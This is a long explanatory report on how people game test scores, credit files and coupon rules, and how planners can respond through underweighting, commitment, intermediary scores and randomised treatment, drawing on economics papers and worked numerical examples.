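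Families also buy more tutoring when tests matter more, as the theory predicts. *The Effect of College Entrance Exam Policies on Test Preparation and Tutoring* (2025) estimates that when American states make a college entrance exam compulsory, the prevalence of private tutoring rises by an additional 16 percent. The increase is larger in areas with higher incomes and more education.

But the gains from preparation look much smaller once researchers account for existing differences between students who prepare and those who don't, and for the improvement most people make when they retake a test. In a study by Briggs described in Education Week (2001), the average gain after such adjustments was 14 to 15 points on the maths section of the SAT and 6 to 8 on the verbal section, each with a maximum of 800. The College Board, which runs the SAT, first reported an average improvement of 115 points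 for students who spent 20 hours on its free online course. According to Brookings, that figure didn't subtract the improvement students would have made anyway. A later report found a difference of 21 points between students who used the course for at least six hours and students who didn't use it.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but they are few and mostly old. One found that a six-week computerised vocabulary programme raised SAT verbal scores by about 40 points, though the test now emphasises vocabulary much less. Another, by the company behind the rival ACT, gave students free access to an online course and found no effect on scores, but more than half of those students never opened the course.

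If coaching adds about 22 points, it probably makes scores only slightly less informative across students in general. Suppose total scores have a standard deviation of 200 points and a random half of students get coaching. Coaching then accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variance in scores. It can still determine who gets the last few places at a selective college. There are no rigorous studies of intensive private tutoring, where the differences in access are probably greatest.

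Brookings concludes that preparation explains only a small part of the gap in test scores between social classes. Most of the gap comes from years of unequal education. That education changes what students know, so its effect on scores isn't manipulation as this report uses the term.

### When teachers change the marks

Teachers can manipulate scores too. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studies New York's Regents exams, which students have to pass to graduate from high school. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams taken at their own school. The most important cutoffs were 55 and 65 points out of 100, and unusually many students scored at or just above them. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that a score of 65 was five times as common as a 64 on the English exam and 14 times as common on the history exam. Students could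 hardly have aimed for these scores, because only the markers had the charts that converted correct answers into points.

Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the scores in core subjects that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6 percent of all exams taken. The inflated share of these borderline scores ranged from 24 percent at a school near the bottom of the distribution to almost 60 percent at one near the top. In effect, a student's gaming ability depended on their school, so two students with the same borderline answers could have very different chances of passing.

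Teachers showed little sign of responding to bonuses or school ratings, and seem mainly to have wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Manipulation fell by about 80 percent in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had just missed a cutoff. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

The researchers also estimated how an inflated score affected the student who got it, by comparing students before and after these reforms. It raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The researchers think some students moved on without the basics when they would otherwise have retaken the exam and learned the material properly. Manipulation that teaches nothing can therefore still help some of the people it lets through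 and harm others.

### Whether preparation teaches something

A student who prepares for an exam may learn something, unlike one whose teacher adds two points to the score. A college may also want to know about gaming ability if people who prepare well are hard-working or quick to learn. Higher stakes could then make a score more useful to the college even as it becomes a worse measure of natural scores. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge this possibility, which is consistent with their theorem because the theorem concerns only how informative the score is about each trait.

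*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) tests this question using Brazil's ENEM exam. The exam began as a way to measure the quality of high schools, so it had low stakes for students. From 2009, federal universities, which are free and very selective, began to use it for admissions in place of their own exams. Some switched immediately and others took five years or more. Because most students attend university in their home state, the exam had higher stakes in some states than in others during this period. The paper compares how results changed as universities switched, using data on about 2.5 million final-year students at schools where many students took the exam every year regardless of the stakes.

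When a state's federal universities went from not using the exam to relying on it entirely, the gap in scores between private and public school students grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9 percent. Private school students did better, while public school students' scores in the core subjects hardly changed. A private school student who would otherwise have just qualified for a middle-ranked programme gained enough to qualify for one at the 58th percentile. For private schools that followed a curriculum designed by test preparation companies, the gap with public schools grew by 0.18 standard deviations.

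Yet the scores became better at predicting how students would do later. On most measures, their correlation with staying in college or graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Predictions of graduation also improved among students in the same college programmes, so the scores became more predictive not only because higher scores got people into better universities. The results for wages were inconclusive because many of the students were still in college. Private school students improved on a wide range of questions, and the skills they improved most tended to be those that best predicted success in college.

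This is good evidence against the idea that preparation always makes a test less useful. It doesn't show how the ENEM would have worked if nobody had prepared for any exam, because many students had previously been preparing for the universities' own exams and switched to preparing for the ENEM. Some may also have tried harder on the day once the ENEM counted, which would make scores more accurate without any extra learning. Reyes and colleagues can't observe effort, so they can't fully separate these explanations.

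Predicting who will graduate is also different from deciding who should get a place. A student from a rich family may be very likely to graduate from any university, while a place at a selective one might help someone with a lower score much more. The Brazilian results don't show whether high-stakes scores identify the students with the largest treatment effects. A university that cares about those effects would have to measure them separately, for example by comparing applicants just above and just below its admission threshold.

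## Committing to give manipulable data less weight

When people differ in gaming ability, the planner can't infer their natural scores from the scores they show. But it can reduce manipulation by committing to give the scores less weight. In their paper on manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik work out how much less weight to give them.

### One score and one weight

Suppose a college bases the size of each student's scholarship on a test score. It wants the scholarship $y$ to match the student's natural score $\eta$, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. It uses a linear rule, $y = \beta x + \beta_0$, where $x$ is the score the student shows and $\beta$ is the weight on that score. Each student raises their score by $\beta$ times their gaming ability $\gamma$, so $x = \eta + \beta\gamma$.

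To keep the arithmetic simple, measure $\eta$ and $\gamma$ as deviations from their averages, give each a variance of 1, and suppose they are unrelated. The constant $\beta_0$ is then zero, and the college's error for one student is

$$y-\eta = \beta(\eta+\beta\gamma)-\eta = -(1-\beta)\,\eta + \beta^2\gamma.$$

The average squared error is therefore

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between students, and the second is the loss from gaming. Gaming ability is multiplied by $\beta$ twice, because students raise their scores in proportion to the weight and the college then applies the weight to the raised scores.

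A college has a loss of 1 if it ignores the score, and the same loss if it takes the score at face value ($\beta=1$), because gaming then adds as much error as the score removes.

The second college will notice that its scholarships don't match students well. A regression on the new data gives a weight of $1/(1+\beta^2)$, which is 0.5. Students game less with that weight, so the next regression gives 0.8, and the following two give 0.61 and 0.73. The weights settle at 0.682, the fixed point, where $\beta^3+\beta=1$. The weight that minimises $L(\beta)$ is 0.590, which satisfies $2\beta^3+\beta=1$ instead. The extra 2 appears because a college that commits accounts for the effect of its weight on gaming, which the regressions leave out.

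Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the college made the best linear use of the scores it observes. *Misallocation loss* is the additional error from not doing so.

| Weight on the score | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.590 (commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
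| 0.682 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (face value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the fixed point, misallocation loss is at its minimum, so a small change in the weight hardly affects it. But information loss falls when the college reduces the weight. Lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces information loss by about 0.0064 and raises misallocation loss by only 0.0004. The college should keep lowering the weight until the two effects balance, which happens at 0.590. At that point, a new regression would give the scores a weight of 0.74.

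Most of the improvement comes from not taking the score at face value. Moving from the fixed point to the commitment weight lowers the college's loss by only another 9 percent. It also cuts students' gaming costs by about 25 percent, because those costs rise with the square of the weight, but the college's loss doesn't include this saving.

### When natural scores and gaming ability are related

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear weight is always positive and always lower than any positive fixed-point weight, whatever the correlation between natural scores and gaming ability. The gap depends on $k$, the ratio from the previous section that rises with the stakes and with differences in gaming ability. If natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated, the fixed point satisfies $k^2\beta^3+\beta=1$ and the commitment weight satisfies $2k^2\beta^3+\beta=1$. The commitment weight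 is then always at least about 79 percent of the fixed-point weight. Commitment also lowers the loss only modestly, by 9 percent when $k=1$, 8 percent when $k=2$ and 4 percent when $k=10$.

Correlation can change this considerably. With $k=1$, the results are:

| Correlation | Fixed-point weight | Loss | Commitment weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.759 | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.590 | 0.289 |
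| 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.151 | 0.607 | 0.145 |

A positive correlation is plausible for test scores, since richer families can pay for both good schools and test preparation. Gaming then does less damage, because the students who raise their scores most tend to be those with high natural scores. A negative correlation is plausible for online shops, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell lower-quality goods. Gaming then narrows the gap in reviews between good and bad sellers. A regression compensates by giving the reviews a higher weight, which encourages more gaming. Commitment helps more in this case, lowering the loss by 19 percent.

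In an extreme case, commitment removes almost all of the planner's loss. Suppose the correlation is close to −1 and $k$ is just above one quarter. With a weight of 2, gaming halves everyone's distance from the average, and doubling the scores restores the right distances, so the loss is close to zero. But the only fixed point, a weight that a new regression on the gamed data would reproduce, is close to 4. At that weight, gaming wipes out nearly all the differences between people's scores, and the planner does hardly better than if it ignored the data. "Less weight" therefore means less than at the fixed point, and the best weight can still be greater than 1 if people with low natural scores are better at gaming.

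The result also depends on what the planner wants. A government that cares about the effort people waste on gaming should reduce the weight further, while an employer that benefits from that effort may want to increase it. A college that also values gaming ability may want the scholarship to match a mixture of the two traits. In the simple case above, the college should give the score more weight than the fixed point does if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of the mixture.

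### Several covariates and a published score

Planners often use several covariates, and some are easier to manipulate than others. A borrower can spread spending over several credit cards to use less of each card's limit, without becoming less likely to default. The length of a credit history is harder to change. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the linear model to such cases and adds an intermediary, such as the American credit-scoring company FICO. The intermediary sees all the covariates and publishes a single score, and a lender who sees only the score decides how much credit to give.

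Consider an example with two covariates. The natural value of each equals the borrower's creditworthiness plus an independent error, and all of these have a variance of 1. Gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 for credit history and 2 for card use. Solving Ball's equations gives these weights and average squared errors:

| Arrangement | Weight on credit history | Weight on card use | Error |
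|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |
| Lender sees both covariates | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The second row is the fixed point and the last row is the commitment rule.

The intermediary wants the lender's decisions to be accurate, but it can't publish a score with the commitment weights. The lender would realise that the score understates the differences between borrowers and would scale it up. Borrowers would foresee this and game the score more. The score therefore has to be right on average, so that a lender who knows nothing else does best to take it at face value. Ball calls this condition *obedience*.

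The intermediary can still shift weight from one covariate to the other without violating obedience. Given how borrowers respond to the score in the third row, a lender who could see both covariates would give credit history a weight of 0.335 and card use a weight of 0.289. The score gives more weight to credit history and less to card use. The lender knows this but can't undo it, because it can't tell from a single number how much came from each covariate. Hiding information from the lender therefore partly makes up for its lack of commitment.

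When the errors in the covariates are independent, Ball finds a simple way to order them. For each covariate, take

$$\frac{(\text{standard deviation of the error in its natural value})^3}{\text{standard deviation of gaming ability}}.$$

The lower this ratio, the more the score underweights the covariate compared with the weight that would look right afterwards. A covariate's relative weight is lower when people differ more in their ability to game it and, more surprisingly, when its natural value is more accurate. An accurate covariate still gets more weight than an inaccurate one that is equally easy to game, but its weight falls further below the one a regression would give it. If the ratio is the same for every covariate, the intermediary can't improve on showing the lender everything. Nor can it help with a linear score if there is only one covariate, because the lender could work out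 the covariate from the score.

In the example, the score achieves only about a quarter of the small gain from commitment. It can do better when the covariates differ more. If borrowers can't manipulate their credit history at all and gaming ability for card use has a standard deviation of 10, the errors are 0.4290 with full disclosure, 0.4229 with a score and 0.4223 with commitment, so the score achieves about nine-tenths of the gain. But even full commitment recovers only about 7 percent of the accuracy lost to gaming, so the choice of weights matters much less here than whether the covariates can be gamed.

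A score also provides commitment only if lenders cannot access the underlying data. Ball's model has a single intermediary. He considers this a reasonable approximation of FICO, which has about 90 percent of its market. It is an open question whether competing intermediaries could keep any of the gain.

### The temptation to revise the rule

A planner that uses the data directly has to resist the temptation to raise the weight itself. In the scholarship example, if the college raises the weight from 0.590 to 0.74 before students can respond, its loss for that year falls from 0.289 to 0.258. The next students respond to the new weight, and the loss rises to 0.370.

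An even simpler model of Frankel and Kartik's shows the temptation. Suppose half of all borrowers are careful and always have clean credit files. The rest are careless, but can make their files look clean at a cost equal to 0.4 units of credit. The lender would like to give 1 unit to careful borrowers and nothing to careless ones. If it can't commit, everyone shows a clean file and gets 0.5 units, for a loss of 0.25. If it can commit, it should promise 0.7 units for a clean file and 0.3 for any other. The difference of 0.4 is no more than the cost of cleaning up a file, so nobody does it, and the loss falls to 0.09. The lender then knows exactly which borrowers are careless, but still has to lend them 0.3 units. Everyone who can manipulate faces the same cost here, so commitment can help even when gaming ability is equal, if the data have an upper limit.

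A planner that will face many more rounds has some reason to keep its promise. Compared with staying at 0.590, the college gains 0.031 in the year it switches and loses 0.080 in the next. An administrator who is judged on one year's results doesn't have this reason. It also disappears under competition, as in the earlier case of the single bank. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions may therefore become less accurate as competition between colleges increases, leaving a possible role for government intervention.

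Another way to commit is to revise the rule rarely. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that who in effect moves first depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adjust to it, so its designer in effect moves first. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers move first, because the filter adapts to each new kind of email before they change it again. Drivers for ride-sharing platforms have exploited this kind of quick adaptation by logging off together, waiting for the algorithm to raise fares and then logging back on.

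But fast revision isn't always bad for the planner. Zrnic and colleagues find that in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, both sides can prefer the people being classified to move first. The scholarship example suggests why. If the college always re-estimates its rule, it subtracts the average amount of gaming, so students as a group gain nothing from gaming and lose what they put into it. If they could act together, they wouldn't game at all, and the college's loss would be zero. But this treats the students as a single player. One applicant among thousands has no noticeable effect on the next regression and still gains from a higher score, so the result is a poor guide to admissions or lending unless people can coordinate.

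### Rules that aren't linear

So far the planner has had to choose a linear rule. In a 2020 presentation of their work, Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but they defend linear rules as simple to use and easier to verify and commit to. Linear rules also have a technical defence. If traits follow a bell curve or a related distribution, the planner's best reply to linear gaming is linear, so the linear fixed point remains a fixed point when any rule is allowed. This doesn't make the linear rule with the commitment weight the best of all possible rules.

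Ball constructs a nonlinear rule that beats every linear one when gaming ability varies enough. The planner accepts only two values of the covariate, a high one and a low one, and gives a terrible decision to anyone who shows anything else. If the two values are very far apart, people sort themselves almost entirely by their natural covariate, with those above the average choosing the high value. If natural covariates are normally distributed, knowing which half a person belongs to leaves about 36 percent of the variance unexplained, whereas the best linear rule leaves 46 percent when $k=2$. But nearly everyone has to make an enormous change to reach either value. The rule also requires that people control their covariate perfectly, that the planner measures it without error and that nobody can refuse to take part. Ball doesn't consider the rule realistic, but it shows that the results for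 linear rules don't extend to all rules, and that a rule can be more accurate while imposing far higher manipulation costs.

Some evidence supports linear commitment rules in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without accounting for it.

### Matching people is not the same as treating them

Munro's distinction between prediction and treatment raises the more basic objection that the planner in these models wants to estimate a trait, not to treat the people who benefit.

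The two aims coincide in some cases. Suppose the planner chooses an amount of treatment $y$, and the benefit net of cost is $\eta y - y^2/2$. The best amount for each person is $\eta$, and the loss from giving a different amount is half the squared error, so the commitment weight of 0.590 still applies. The amount could be the size of a loan or the hours of tutoring, if people with higher natural covariates should get more.

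It doesn't describe the coupon shop, where each customer either gets a coupon or doesn't. Suppose a planner multiplies every score by 0.590 and then treats everyone above the average. The same people get treated as without the multiplication, so people's reasons to manipulate are unchanged. Errors also matter differently, because a large error about someone who would benefit greatly does no harm if they still get treated, while a small error about someone close to the cutoff can reverse the decision.

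A planner with a yes-or-no treatment who wants to weaken the incentive to manipulate has to make the chance of treatment, rather than the estimate, depend less on the data. Munro describes giving people with a positive CATE a treatment probability below one as a form of underweighting.

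## Giving the treatment with a probability below one

The coupon shop can underweight its cart data by giving coupons to only some of the customers who wait. Take Munro's version of the example again, in which always-buyers' waiting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars. If a waiting customer gets a coupon with probability $p$, waiting is worth $5p$ dollars to an always-buyer, so a share $p/2$ of always-buyers wait. Profit per customer is

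$$5 + 0.5\times 3.75p - 0.5\times\frac{p}{2}\times 5p = 5 + 1.875p - 1.25p^2.$$

A guaranteed coupon earns the shop 5.625 dollars per customer. The best probability of giving the coupon is 0.75, which earns 5.703 dollars. The shop then denies the coupon to a quarter of the reluctant buyers, all of whom it would like to reach. But the share of always-buyers who wait falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, and a quarter of those who wait get nothing. The improvement is only about 8 cents per customer, which raises the shop's share of the possible gain from targeting from 33 to 37.5 percent.

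### Two effects of a higher probability

When people respond, each rule produces its own mix of people at each covariate value, and therefore its own CATE. Write $\tau_\pi(x)$ for the CATE at $x$ under rule $\pi$, and $P_\pi(x)$ for the share of people who show $x$. Munro proves that a small increase in the probability of treatment at $x$ changes the mean outcome at the rate

$$\underbrace{P_\pi(x)\,\tau_\pi(x)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{s_\pi(x)}_{\text{response}}.$$

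The direct effect comes from treating more of the people who already show $x$. The response comes from people who change what they show because $x$ has become more attractive. If the covariate takes separate values and $\tau_i$ is a person's own treatment effect,

$$s_\pi(x)=\sum_{x'\neq x}\big(\pi(x')-\pi(x)\big)\,E\!\left[\tau_i\,\frac{\partial \Pr(X_i=x'\mid\tau_i)}{\partial \pi(x)}\right].$$

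Someone who switches from $x'$ to $x$ raises their chance of treatment by $\pi(x)-\pi(x')$. This changes the mean outcome by that amount times their treatment effect, so the response is negative if the people who switch to a higher chance of treatment have negative treatment effects.

At the best rule, the two terms must add up to zero wherever the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Their sum can't be negative where the probability is 1, or positive where it is 0. In the coupon shop they look like this, in dollars per unit of probability:

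| Coupon probability | Always-buyers who wait | CATE among waiting customers | Direct effect | Response | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.75 | 1.875 | 0 | 5.000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.00 | 1.250 | −0.625 | 5.625 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 1.36 | 0.938 | −0.938 | 5.703 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.625 | −1.250 | 5.625 |

A shop that tossed a coin for each waiting customer would earn as much as one that guaranteed the coupon. A shop that looked only at the CATE would always guarantee it, because the CATE among waiting customers is positive in every row.

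The theorem requires the mix of people at each covariate value to change gradually as the rule changes. Munro's spread of waiting costs ensures this. The theorem wouldn't apply if every always-buyer had the same waiting cost, because they would all start to wait at the same probability.

### When a cutoff rule survives

To test a cutoff rule, the planner has to look at the people who are only just willing to manipulate their data under it. In the coupon shop, these are always-buyers whose waiting cost is close to 5 dollars. In a 2022 version of the paper, Munro shows that, for a yes-or-no covariate, the cutoff rule meets the condition if the average treatment effect among these people is zero or positive.

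If the people close to switching have a negative average effect, the rule may still pass, because it fails only when the harm they do outweighs the direct effect. Suppose waiting costs were spread between 0 and 20 dollars instead of 0 and 10. An always-buyer with a coupon would still cost the shop 5 dollars, but fewer always-buyers would be close to switching. With a guaranteed coupon, the direct effect would be 1.25 and the response −0.625, so the shop should keep the guarantee.

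The planner therefore needs to know how many people are close to switching and how the treatment affects them. An ordinary randomised experiment doesn't reveal this, because it doesn't change the rule that people respond to. Munro proposes changing the rule repeatedly and comparing the results.

Munro's product-upgrade example passes the test, because the reward draws only advanced customers into the certification course. The firm earns 5 dollars from a customer who doesn't get an upgrade offer. It earns 10 dollars from an advanced customer who gets one, but only 1 dollar from a basic customer, whom the offer annoys. The two types are equally common. Half of the advanced customers would take the course even without a reward. If completing the course guarantees an offer, three-quarters of advanced customers take it, and profit per customer is

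$$0.5\times(0.75\times10+0.25\times5)+0.5\times5=6.875.$$

If nobody responded to the rule, profit would be only 6.25. Lowering the chance of an offer would give advanced customers less reason to identify themselves, so the firm should guarantee the offer.

Meeting the condition proves that a rule is the best only if the objective is concave, meaning that each further increase in a probability adds less than the one before. The upgrade objective is convex, although Munro's appendix describes it as concave. The best rule must therefore set each probability to 0 or 1, and comparing the four possibilities confirms that the cutoff rule is the best.

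### What happens as waiting gets cheaper

Now suppose always-buyers' waiting costs are spread evenly between 0 and $C$ dollars. As long as some of them still check out immediately, a share $5p/C$ waits, and profit is

$$5+1.875p-\frac{12.5p^2}{C}.$$

For $C$ up to about 13.3, the best probability is $0.075C$, and it earns $0.0703C$ more than giving no coupons. Above 13.3, the shop should guarantee the coupon.

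| Highest waiting cost | Profit with a guaranteed coupon | Best probability | Profit at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.375 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.375 | 0.15 | 5.14 |
| 6 | 4.79 | 0.45 | 5.42 |
| 10 | 5.625 | 0.75 | 5.70 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |

Randomising matters much more when manipulation is cheap. If the highest cost is 6 dollars, guaranteeing the coupon is worse than offering no coupons, while offering it with probability 0.45 earns 63 cents more than guaranteeing it. As costs approach zero, the best probability and the gain from targeting both fall to zero, as when reports are free.

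The shop earns more than it would by giving no coupons if it uses any probability below twice the best one, so it doesn't need to find the best probability exactly. If the highest cost is 6 dollars but the shop mistakenly uses a probability of 0.75, it still earns 5.23.

Even with the best lottery, the shop still earns less when waiting costs differ among always-buyers. When waiting cost every always-buyer 2 dollars, the shop could earn 5.75. If costs average 2 dollars but are spread between 0 and 4, the best probability is 0.3, and the shop earns only 5.28. It can't keep everyone from waiting, because some always-buyers hardly mind it and would wait for even a small chance of a coupon. At the best probability, 37.5 percent of always-buyers wait, and this share is the same for any highest cost up to 13.3 dollars.

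### A chance for people on the wrong side

Munro's theorem also allows the opposite kind of randomisation, in which people with a negative CATE sometimes get the treatment. A small difference between the two treatment probabilities discourages manipulation, and the planner can reduce that difference by lowering the higher probability or raising the lower one.

The choice depends on the average treatment effect in the whole population. If the planner raises both probabilities by the same amount, nobody has a new reason to switch, and the mean outcome changes by that amount times the average effect. In the coupon shop the average effect is −0.625 dollars, so the shop should make both probabilities as low as possible without changing the difference between them, which means giving no coupons to customers who check out immediately.

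Suppose instead that always-buyers who get a coupon later buy other things that bring the shop 2 dollars, so the coupon's effect on them is −3 dollars. The coupon's average effect across all customers is now positive. If waiting costs are spread between 0 and 6 dollars, the best rule guarantees a coupon to customers who wait and gives one with probability 0.4 to those who check out immediately. This rule earns 5.83 dollars per customer, compared with 5.63 for guaranteeing coupons only to customers who wait and 5.70 for giving only those customers coupons with the best probability below one. Everybody who checks out immediately is an always-buyer, so the extra coupons all lose money directly, but because of them fewer always-buyers wait.

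### Softening a cutoff on a score

A shop with a more detailed signal can also raise the cutoff. Munro simulates a shop that sees a numerical score, which tends to be higher for reluctant buyers. Always-buyers can raise their scores at a cost that increases with the square of the change and differs between people, while reluctant buyers never adjust theirs. The shop chooses the best rule from a family of S-shaped curves, which range from almost flat to almost a cutoff.

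If nobody manipulates the score, the best curve is close to a cutoff and earns 5.72 dollars per customer. With manipulation, the same curve earns 5.49 dollars. The best curve under manipulation is less steep, so the chance of a coupon rises more gradually with the score, and it earns 5.55 dollars. Using the less steep curve therefore recovers about a quarter of what the shop lost to manipulation.

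The family includes steep curves with a higher cutoff, so in this example a softer rule performs better than a stricter one. But when everyone faces the same cost, a higher cutoff can undo manipulation completely, because people who should get the treatment also raise their scores to meet it. Reluctant buyers in the simulation don't raise their scores, so a higher cutoff would exclude more of them.

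### The evidence from Alibaba

Munro's evidence that shoppers respond to cart discounts comes from *How Do Price Promotions Affect Customer Behavior on Retailing Platforms?* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2018), a short report on the Alibaba experiment. The promotion targeted customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. It ran from 12 March to 11 April 2016, according to Olin Business School's *Olin study* (2019). UCLA Anderson Review reports that the median discount was 13 percent and that the offer raised the chance of a purchase by 173 percent among customers who saw it.

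Munro suggests that giving these coupons with a probability of 80 percent might have brought in more revenue than giving them to every targeted customer. The experiment provides little support for this. If waiting costs are spread evenly from zero, as in the coupon example, withholding the coupon from some targeted customers raises revenue only if more than 37.5 percent of always-buyers would wait for a guaranteed coupon. The small change in behaviour after the promotion ended doesn't show how many would.

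Munro also says that customers leave products in their carts that they might otherwise have bought immediately, but the researchers found an increase in how often customers put products they had viewed into the cart. These customers also viewed 0.53 percent more products in the following month, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest in shopping.

*The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* finds that these changes spread to sellers who hadn't offered promotions, which may be its most important finding for randomised coupons. When a single retailer guarantees coupons and customers learn to wait for them, other sellers bear part of the cost, so the retailer has less reason than the platform to limit coupons.

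### What customers lose

Munro's shop maximises profit, but its customers prefer the guaranteed coupon. Reluctant buyers gain 3.75 dollars on average from a coupon, and always-buyers who wait gain 5 dollars minus their waiting cost. With a guaranteed coupon, the average gain over all customers is 2.50 dollars. With a probability of 0.75 it is

$$0.5\times0.75\times3.75+0.5\int_0^{3.75}\frac{3.75-c}{10}\,dc\approx1.76.$$

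The April 2023 preprint gives this figure as 1.875, but the model's assumptions imply 1.76. Customers therefore lose 74 cents on average so that the shop can earn another 8 cents. Always-buyers spend less on waiting, but this saving is much smaller than the value of the coupons customers lose.

A planner who values a dollar for customers at more than a seventh of a dollar of profit would choose differently. Raising both coupon probabilities by the same amount doesn't change who waits, and each unit of probability costs the shop 0.625 dollars and gives customers 4.375. This planner should therefore keep raising both probabilities until every waiting customer gets a coupon. A planner who values customers' dollars and profit equally should give everyone a coupon, so that nobody has a reason to wait.

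Randomising is therefore easiest to justify when the treatment is expensive to provide and the people who manipulate their data gain little from it. In the upgrade example, the most profitable rule also leaves customers better off than offering the upgrade to a random half of them.

### Equal people, unequal results

Under a lottery, two applicants with the same data can get different results. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may forbid this. They also show that, in their model, if a random rule classifies people more accurately than every cutoff rule, the planner can always do better by switching to another rule once people have responded to it.

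The coupon shop has the same problem. Once customers have responded to a probability of 0.75, the shop could give a coupon to everyone who waited and earn 5.94 dollars. But the next customers would expect this, and profit would fall to 5.625 dollars. The commitment rule gives the coupon with probability 0.75, and the guaranteed coupon is a fixed-point rule because the CATE among waiting customers remains positive.

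Competition makes it harder to run a lottery. If two colleges each independently admit an applicant with probability one half, the applicant has a 75 percent chance of getting into at least one. Colleges would have to coordinate their probabilities to keep the overall chance low enough, and each one would still prefer to admit the best applicants it could identify.

Braverman and Garg suggest making the data noisier instead, because it's easier to limit what a planner sees than to make it ignore something it knows. Suppose the shop's software recorded only three out of every four waiting carts, chosen at random. The shop could then give a coupon for every recorded cart, which would have the same effect as the 0.75 lottery. It would treat customers who looked the same to it equally, and it would have no reason to change the rule. The average effect of a coupon among customers without a recorded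 cart would be about −2.74 dollars, because the shop couldn't tell the reluctant buyers among them from the always-buyers who had checked out immediately.

A planner can also randomise over the data it checks. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider a planner that draws a new classifier for each person from an announced distribution. The best such distribution does at least as well as the best single classifier, because the planner can put all the probability on that one. It can do better if several classifiers are equally good but people can't easily game all of them.

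For example, suppose a lender can check either an applicant's savings or their payment history. Good borrowers pass both checks, and faking either record costs 60 percent of what the loan is worth. If the lender always makes the same check, bad borrowers will fake that record. If it tosses a coin to choose the check, faking one record gives only a 50 percent chance of a loan, which isn't worth the cost, and faking both costs more than the loan is worth. Nobody fakes anything, and good borrowers always get loans. A lender that could afford both checks every time could get the same result without tossing a coin.

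### When people misjudge the odds

A lottery discourages manipulation only if people notice that the reward has become less certain. Munro considers people who respond as if the treatment were guaranteed. If all always-buyers do this, half of them wait whatever the probability $p$ is, and profit is $5+0.625p$. Profit at a probability of 0.75 is then 5.47 dollars, less than with a guaranteed coupon. If fewer than half of always-buyers do this, withholding the coupon from some customers still raises profit.

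Randomising works better under other attitudes to uncertainty. Always-buyers who dislike lotteries might value a 75 percent chance of a 5-dollar coupon at only 3 dollars. Then 30 percent of them wait, and the shop earns 5.84. Munro also mentions people who value a treatment only if its probability is above one half. If always-buyers behaved like this, the shop could set the probability at exactly one half, and none of them would wait. It would earn 5.94. Munro's condition doesn't cover this case, because behaviour jumps at one half.

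A shop that announces a lottery should therefore check how customers respond to it instead of assuming that they calculate its average payoff.

### Planning for the worst case

Many statisticians who worry that a population will change choose the treatment rule that does best in the worst case. They usually take the worst case over all populations similar enough to the one in their data. Munro compares the commitment rule with a worst-case rule that instead covers all populations that could result from people's responses to any rule. If the sign of the CATE at each covariate value is the same in all these populations, the worst-case rule is the ordinary positive-CATE rule.

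In the coupon shop with costs of up to 10 dollars, the CATE among waiting customers is never below 0.83, so the worst-case rule gives them the coupon with certainty and earns 5.625. It misses the extra 8 cents because it holds customers' worst-case behaviour fixed whatever the shop does. It therefore counts the sales to reluctant buyers lost by lowering the coupon probability, but not the effect on waiting.

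The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. If the highest waiting cost is 6 dollars, a guaranteed coupon attracts so many always-buyers that the CATE among waiting customers is negative. A shop that prepares for this behaviour gives no coupons and earns 5 dollars, although a coupon probability of 0.45 would earn 5.42. Bong's rule for limiting the loss in the worst-off group is cautious in a different way, since it accounts for people's actual responses but is restricted to cutoffs.

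Munro suggests that combining the two approaches might help when people respond differently after a rule is introduced than they did when the planner measured their responses. For example, a shop could plan for the worst case for waiting costs while accounting for how its rule affects who waits. If it knows only that costs are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of at least 6 dollars, the worst case is a maximum of exactly 6 dollars, because fewer always-buyers wait when costs are higher. A treatment probability of 0.45 then guarantees a profit of at least 5.42 dollars per customer.

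## Rules that remove the reason to manipulate

Lowering the chance of a coupon discourages some always-buyers from waiting, but others still wait. A planner could instead use a *falsification-proof rule*, under which nobody gains by showing anything but their natural covariate. People then devote no resources to manipulation, and the planner sees their natural covariates. But few rules have this property, and even the best of them may target the treatment less well than a rule that people manipulate.

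### Why honesty costs nothing when reports are free

When misreporting is costless, the planner can do just as well using only rules that give people no reason to lie. This follows from the *revelation principle*, a central result of mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the designer doesn't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version to Gibbard in 1973 and more general versions to several later researchers, including Roger Myerson.

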